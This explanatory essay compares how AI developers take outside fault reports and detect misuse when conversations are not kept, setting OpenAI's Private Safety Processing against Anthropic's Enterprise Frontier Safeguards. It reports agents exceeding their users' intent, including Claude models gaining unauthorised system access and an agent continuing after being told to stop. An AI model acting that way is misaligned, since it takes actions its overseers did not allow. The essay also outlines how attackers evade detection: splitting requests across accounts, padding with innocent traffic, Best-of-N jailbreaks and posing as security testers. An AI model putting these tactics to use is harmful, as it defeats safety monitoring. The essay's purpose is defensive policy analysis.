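Outsiders will report faults only if they can do so safely. Testing a model often means breaking its terms of use, so researchers may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing, and that developers' policies often discouraged it.

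In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main US anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. As CyberScoop explains, people who study a model's unintended behaviour need similar protection. Their findings, such as a billing assistant giving worse advice to patients with foreign names, aren't necessarily security flaws.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise to authorise and legally protect good-faith testing of AI systems. This should help, but presumably only with companies that adopt it. Even if the model's developer agrees not to take action against a tester, the insurer still could when she tests its app.

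Testers also need somewhere to send their reports. In 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and proposed a scale for grading them from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic later reported finding no evidence of a jailbreak of the highest severity for Fable 5.1.

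A shared scale would be particularly useful to a small developer, which might receive 50 reports in a week and have two people to read them. But the proposed scale covers only cybersecurity, so it wouldn't help the developer decide how urgently to deal with a legal deadline made up by a model.

Reporting channels matter most to developers that have no support desk for end users. ChatGPT users can complain to OpenAI through the product, but a researcher who finds a fault in an insurer's assistant may not know whose model it uses, and the insurer's support staff may mistake the report for a billing question. The developer could ask operators to name the model and link to a reporting page. Researchers can test an open-weight model on their own machines without risking an account ban, but unless the developer gives them a contact address, it may first learn of a fault when they publish it.

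## How is misuse detected when the developer may not keep conversations?

Unlike people who report faults, people who misuse a model don't want the developer to notice, so the developer has to find them itself, mostly from their requests. This is harder if it has promised to delete every request as soon as the model has answered.

### One request or many

Developers use a classifier to check each request as it arrives, even under zero data retention (ZDR), because this doesn't require storing the conversation. It works well for a request that is dangerous by itself, such as one asking how to make a nerve agent.

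Detecting misuse without stored conversations is hard when each request has an innocent explanation. Someone who plans to break into a hospital's network might ask how its login system handles failed passwords, and the next day ask for a program that tries many passwords quickly. The hospital's own security staff might ask for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a similar example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

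Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request. Each such request then doubles the odds that the account is an attacker's. After $n$ of them, the probability is

$$P(\text{attacker}) = \frac{2^n}{2^n + 99{,}999}$$

| What the developer can combine | Probability that the account is an attacker's |
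|---|---|
| 1 request | 0.002% |
| 10 requests | 1% |
| 20 requests | 91% |
| 20 requests spread evenly over five accounts | 0.016% for each account |
| 20 requests, each deleted before the next arrives | 0.002% every time |

One request is not enough to identify an attacker. With ten requests as evidence, a reviewer would have to look at about 100 accounts to find one attacker. With twenty, fewer than one in ten of the accounts reviewed would be innocent.

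An attacker who splits requests across five accounts looks almost innocent on each one. If a shared payment card or internet address links the accounts, the developer can combine the evidence. Deleting each request immediately has the same effect as giving the attacker a new account for each request, and it leaves the developer no earlier requests to link.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once you know whether somebody is an attacker, one request doesn't help you predict the next. Real requests aren't independent. A consultant who tests hospitals' security might send twenty suspicious questions in an afternoon because that is the job. If those twenty questions provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the probability that the sender is an attacker is 0.008%, but a developer that treated all twenty as independent would put it at 91%.

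Attackers can also mix in innocent requests. If each one halves the odds, ten of them bring the probability from the twenty suspicious requests back down to 1%. The reseller network that Anthropic described in February 2026 mixed its traffic this way.

### Does the developer need the text?

In the example above, the developer could delete every request and keep only one number per account, which it doubles each time another suspicious request arrives. Something like this is possible under ZDR, since Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose conversations it deletes.

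But a developer can't tell from scores alone whether twenty requests are separate pieces of evidence or the same question repeated. Repetition can itself be evidence of misuse. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic gives as one of its reasons for storing text, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Each variation may look only mildly suspicious. A developer could compare embeddings instead of the text, but an embedding can reveal a lot about the text it came from, so customers might not accept that either.

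A score also depends on what the classifier could recognise at the time. If a developer learns about a new kind of attack, it can search the last 30 days of stored text for earlier cases, but it can't rescore requests it has deleted.

Storing text for 30 days doesn't help much against a patient attacker. Somebody who sends one suspicious request every two days sends only 15 in that time, which gives a 25% chance of detection in the example. At one request every three days, the chance is 1%.

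### What exposed real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. The attackers broke the work into small technical tasks and told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic reported that this deception kept the group hidden until the company detected its sustained activity. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

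The sustained activity might have shown up in a running score. It is harder to see how Anthropic could have investigated without stored conversations, because it had to find out which organisations to warn. A developer that had kept only scores could have banned the accounts but might not have known who the victims were.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later attack, drawn from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, that involved about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each of the other agents may have received only a harmless-looking step. Finding the same stolen password in two sessions is strong evidence that the sessions are connected, but a system that checks one request at a time can't detect the match.

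Developers can describe attacks in this detail only if they were able to examine the traffic. The published cases are therefore poor evidence of how often people misuse models under zero data retention, where a developer might block a request without finding out what it was part of.

### What the retention settings mean

ZDR is one of several arrangements that OpenAI has for API customers:

| Arrangement | Conversation content OpenAI keeps to look for abuse | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
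|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and replies, usually for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Modified abuse monitoring | None, with rare exceptions for images and files | Only the exceptions |
| ZDR | Same as above | Only the exceptions |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | None, because the customer stores it | Only the exceptions |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted content; for some features, only flagged content and a sample of requests | Only if the law requires it |
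| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Yes |

Modified abuse monitoring and ZDR keep the same content out of the abuse logs, but they differ in what else OpenAI stores. Some API features save a conversation so that an operator's app can continue it later. The insurer can still use these features under modified abuse monitoring. Under ZDR, OpenAI overrides the main setting that saves replies, although a few features still store text if the insurer uses them.

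Customers need OpenAI's approval for either arrangement, and in return they must police their own users and meet any legal duty to moderate or report content. By default, the insurer must also follow OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI has the logs and can look for violations itself.

Even after approving a customer for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI can tell the customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible. It can then move the customer to Private Retention for that model. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose Safety Retention, under which its staff may read flagged conversations.

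Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies after the model has answered. But if its automated systems flag a conversation, it may keep the text for up to two years, according to an earlier version of its retention page.

### June 2026: the 30-day rule for Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers who used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic calls them Covered Models, its term for models that it thinks need extra safeguards because they are much more capable than earlier ones. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

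Anthropic explained at the time that the rule affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), either directly or through a cloud provider. Most customers had nothing to change, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps and many business accounts.

By default, Anthropic also kept its staff from reading the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

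As on Bedrock, a customer could limit the rule to part of its work. The insurer could use Fable to write software and keep ZDR for its members' bills. But the billing assistant would then have to use an older model, so the patients with the most sensitive questions would get a less capable model.

Many customers found this unacceptable. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes two main objections. The first was that having another company store their data would mean notifying their own customers, updating contracts and auditing how Anthropic stored it. The second was about human reviewers. Strict rules limit who may see a law firm's privileged documents or a drug company's safety reports, so these companies wanted any reviewing done by their own staff who had the right training and clearance.

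CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, health-care providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The GDPR doesn't forbid a processor to store personal data for 30 days if it has a valid purpose, a proper contract and good security. But a firm's promise to its own clients may well forbid it, which would also prevent that firm from adopting the models.

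### August and September: two alternatives

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI pointed out that some recent models had required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content, and promised that PSP would let it continue to offer zero data retention (ZDR). Axios drew the same contrast in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

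OpenAI did agree with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Its examples included people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and an AI agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. The companies disagreed mainly about where the conversation text should be while software checks it for these patterns.

Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. The conversations would go into cloud storage that the customer controls. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR.

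As The Stack reported, Anthropic still required customers to store data that its systems could monitor, but it now let them store it in their own cloud accounts. CX Today's headline, which said that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement, was misleading.

The 30-day rule was still the default in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also applies it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The temporary ZDR offer covers the three Fable models, but only for eligible customers' "own internal business applications". A tool for the insurer's claims staff would presumably qualify, but a billing assistant for its members might not. However, some companies that build products on Claude can extend ZDR to their own business customers under terms they agree with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer, for example if somebody misuses it.

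EFS went into beta on 23 November, according to *Articles*, Anthropic's list of its announcements. Pogorelec reports that eligible organisations can use it through Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, and that support for Microsoft Foundry will follow. The first public version of the alternative therefore came almost six months after the retention rule.

OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP and publish a technical white paper in September. Its API documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option and cites the white paper, including an appendix on Private Retention.

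### How the two systems work

Suppose the insurer uses Fable 5.2 with EFS through Anthropic's own API:

1. The member's message reaches Anthropic. Classifiers check it immediately, as they do for everyone, and the model replies.
2. The message and reply go into the insurer's cloud storage, which the insurer can encrypt with its own key. Anthropic keeps no copy once they are there.
3. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a stolen access key.
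4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or replies.
5. The insurer's security team collects the report, presumably looks up the conversations in its own storage, and decides what to do.

PSP is similar, but OpenAI has been clearer about what it learns from a flag:

| | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the text? | With the customer under ZDR; with OpenAI under Private Retention | In the customer's cloud account |
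| Who holds the encryption keys? | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What does the developer receive? | The category and severity of the alert | No conversation content that its staff can read; the flag goes to the customer |
| Who reviews a flag? | The customer, which can share the text with OpenAI if it wants to | The customer |
| Who can act? | The customer, or OpenAI on the basis of the alert | The customer, while Anthropic's usual enforcement still applies |

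If the insurer uses EFS through Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic might then learn even less than it does through its own API.

OpenAI's approach makes some alerts hard to act on, because the company can't read the conversations behind them. Suppose it receives an alert about a severe cyberattack from a bank's account. The bank may be testing its own defences, or a criminal may have stolen its access key. If OpenAI cuts the bank off, it may stop important work for no reason, and if it waits, an attack may continue. The bank can check its own logs and send OpenAI an explanation, but that takes time.

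In both systems, software still has to decrypt the text to examine it. Holding the key protects the insurer if somebody steals the stored files, but the insurer also has to trust that the monitoring software doesn't pass the text on. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, discusses ways to make this easier to check. One is confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Another is remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify which program is running there.

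Tetali lists software updates among the difficulties. A developer wants to update its monitoring whenever it learns of a new attack, but a customer that has verified one version would have to verify the next or trust the developer without checking. Appeals are another difficulty, since somebody has to judge whether a flag was correct.

The guarantees may also be weaker than the August preview suggested. It described text on OpenAI's servers that staff couldn't read because only the customer had the key. The Private Retention rule is a promise with a legal exception, which gives less protection than a technical barrier unless OpenAI also uses customers' keys there.

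Some API features are unavailable under EFS. According to Anthropic's current retention page, customers can't submit new batches, so the insurer couldn't send 4,000 letters to Anthropic's batch service for overnight processing. If the insurer encrypts its data with its own key, it also can't make a Covered Model follow a fixed data format, which many operators use to connect a model to other software.

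### Finding one person behind an operator's account

All these systems have trouble when an operator serves many people. If one of the insurer's 10,000 members is a fraudster, that member's twenty suspicious requests arrive under the same account as everyone else's. To separate requests by person, the developer needs an ID for each member but doesn't need the text.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, accepts a scrambled ID for each end user, but Anthropic lets the operator decide whether to send one. In October 2026 it added user profiles, which let a company identify the end customer for each request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic can then restrict or ban one end customer instead of the company's whole organisation, and the company can check whether a customer has been restricted or banned.

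This is useful even with zero data retention (ZDR). In the earlier example, a developer could delete the conversations but keep a separate score for each profile. The developer would still depend on the insurer to label the requests correctly.

### Is retention necessary?

Anthropic argues that it isn't enough to analyse each interaction and then discard it. The published attacks support this, at least for attackers who split their work into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI's agreement is also good evidence, because the company had a commercial reason to tell customers that nobody needed their data. But neither announcement gives a figure for how many attacks the company would have missed by checking requests one at a time, so it is hard to judge how much storing conversations improves safety.

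Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the answer depends on the customer. For at least three months from September, it let eligible companies use Fable without storing any of their conversations. This makes sense if those companies pose less risk. If only one approved account in 10 million belonged to an attacker, an account that made twenty suspicious requests would have a 9% chance of being an attacker's, rather than 91%. Most of the accounts that the monitoring flagged would then be innocent.

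Approval doesn't protect against stolen keys, because a thief who steals a bank's access key also benefits from the bank's good reputation. Anthropic gives this as one of its main reasons for monitoring traffic over time, which lets it notice when an account starts behaving unusually. Some signs of theft, such as a sudden rise in requests at night, can be detected without the text. Customers can also guard against theft without any monitoring. Since November 2026, Anthropic has let them list the internet addresses from which their keys will work, though the feature is still in beta.

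Keeping conversations also creates risk. If the insurer's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, Anthropic holds about 300,000 of them at any moment under 30-day retention, and normally almost none under zero data retention (ZDR). Limits on what staff may read won't stop a hacker who gets past Anthropic's security, and a court can order a company to preserve whatever it has, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

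Moving the text to the customer's cloud doesn't remove this risk. Storing the text there probably adds little risk for the insurer, which already stores medical claims and may already store these chats. But a law firm that deliberately kept no record of its conversations with an AI would have to start keeping one, and an opponent in a lawsuit might then ask for it.

The case for letting software examine several requests together seems strong for the most capable models. The case for having the developer keep the text is much weaker, because both companies came up with alternatives within three months of Anthropic's rule. Those alternatives are still unproven at catching real attacks.

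### What developers lose when customers review the flags

When a reviewer at an AI company opens a flagged conversation and decides it is harmless, the company gains an example of a mistake its classifier made. It can use such examples to find out why the classifier goes wrong and, if its terms allow, to train a better one. Under EFS, Anthropic's staff can't read customers' conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train its models or classifiers.

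Suppose the monitoring wrongly flags the insurer's fraud investigators as fraudsters, because both discuss how to fake a medical bill. The insurer's security team would recognise its colleagues and close the case within minutes. Unless the team told Anthropic, the monitoring would make the same mistake at the next insurer.

The developer may not know how often its flags are right. If customers receive 1,000 alerts and 50 of them are real, the customers collectively know that 95% were false alarms. OpenAI would have a list of each alert's category and severity, which would look much the same if 500 had been real.

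Customers can volunteer what they find, but their reports will probably be unrepresentative. A company that has lost access because of a false alarm has a good reason to appeal and explain, while one that catches an employee committing fraud has good reasons to deal with it quietly. A developer that learned mainly from appeals would hear about many incorrect flags and few correct ones, and might make its classifiers too lenient. It would hear nothing about the attacks its monitoring missed, because customers would have no alert to investigate.

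In some ways customers are better reviewers than Anthropic. A bank knows whether its own security team was running a test, whereas Anthropic has had trouble telling tests from real attacks in its API traffic. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now staff the alert queue themselves. The largest US banks, which helped design EFS, have staff for this. A small software company might leave the alerts unread for weeks.

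Misuse is also harder to detect when it is spread across several customers. If a criminal steals API keys from five companies and divides the work among them, each company's security team sees only part of the evidence. OpenAI might notice five similar alerts in the same week, but it couldn't compare the conversations unless the companies agreed to share them.

Developers can partly make up for these losses by writing artificial attacks, hiring people to attack the model, and studying misuse in the products where they do keep conversations. Anthropic already trains its enforcement models on flagged chats from its consumer apps, but those chats are poor evidence of how people use stolen corporate keys.

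EFS can also reveal faults in the model itself. Pogorelec reports that it looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

If an agent did the same at a company that uses EFS, the alert would go to that company's security team. The company would be more willing to report this than an employee's fraud, because the model would be at fault. But to reproduce the behavior, Anthropic would need the agent's instructions and the results of its tool calls, which might include the contents of the database the agent had broken into.
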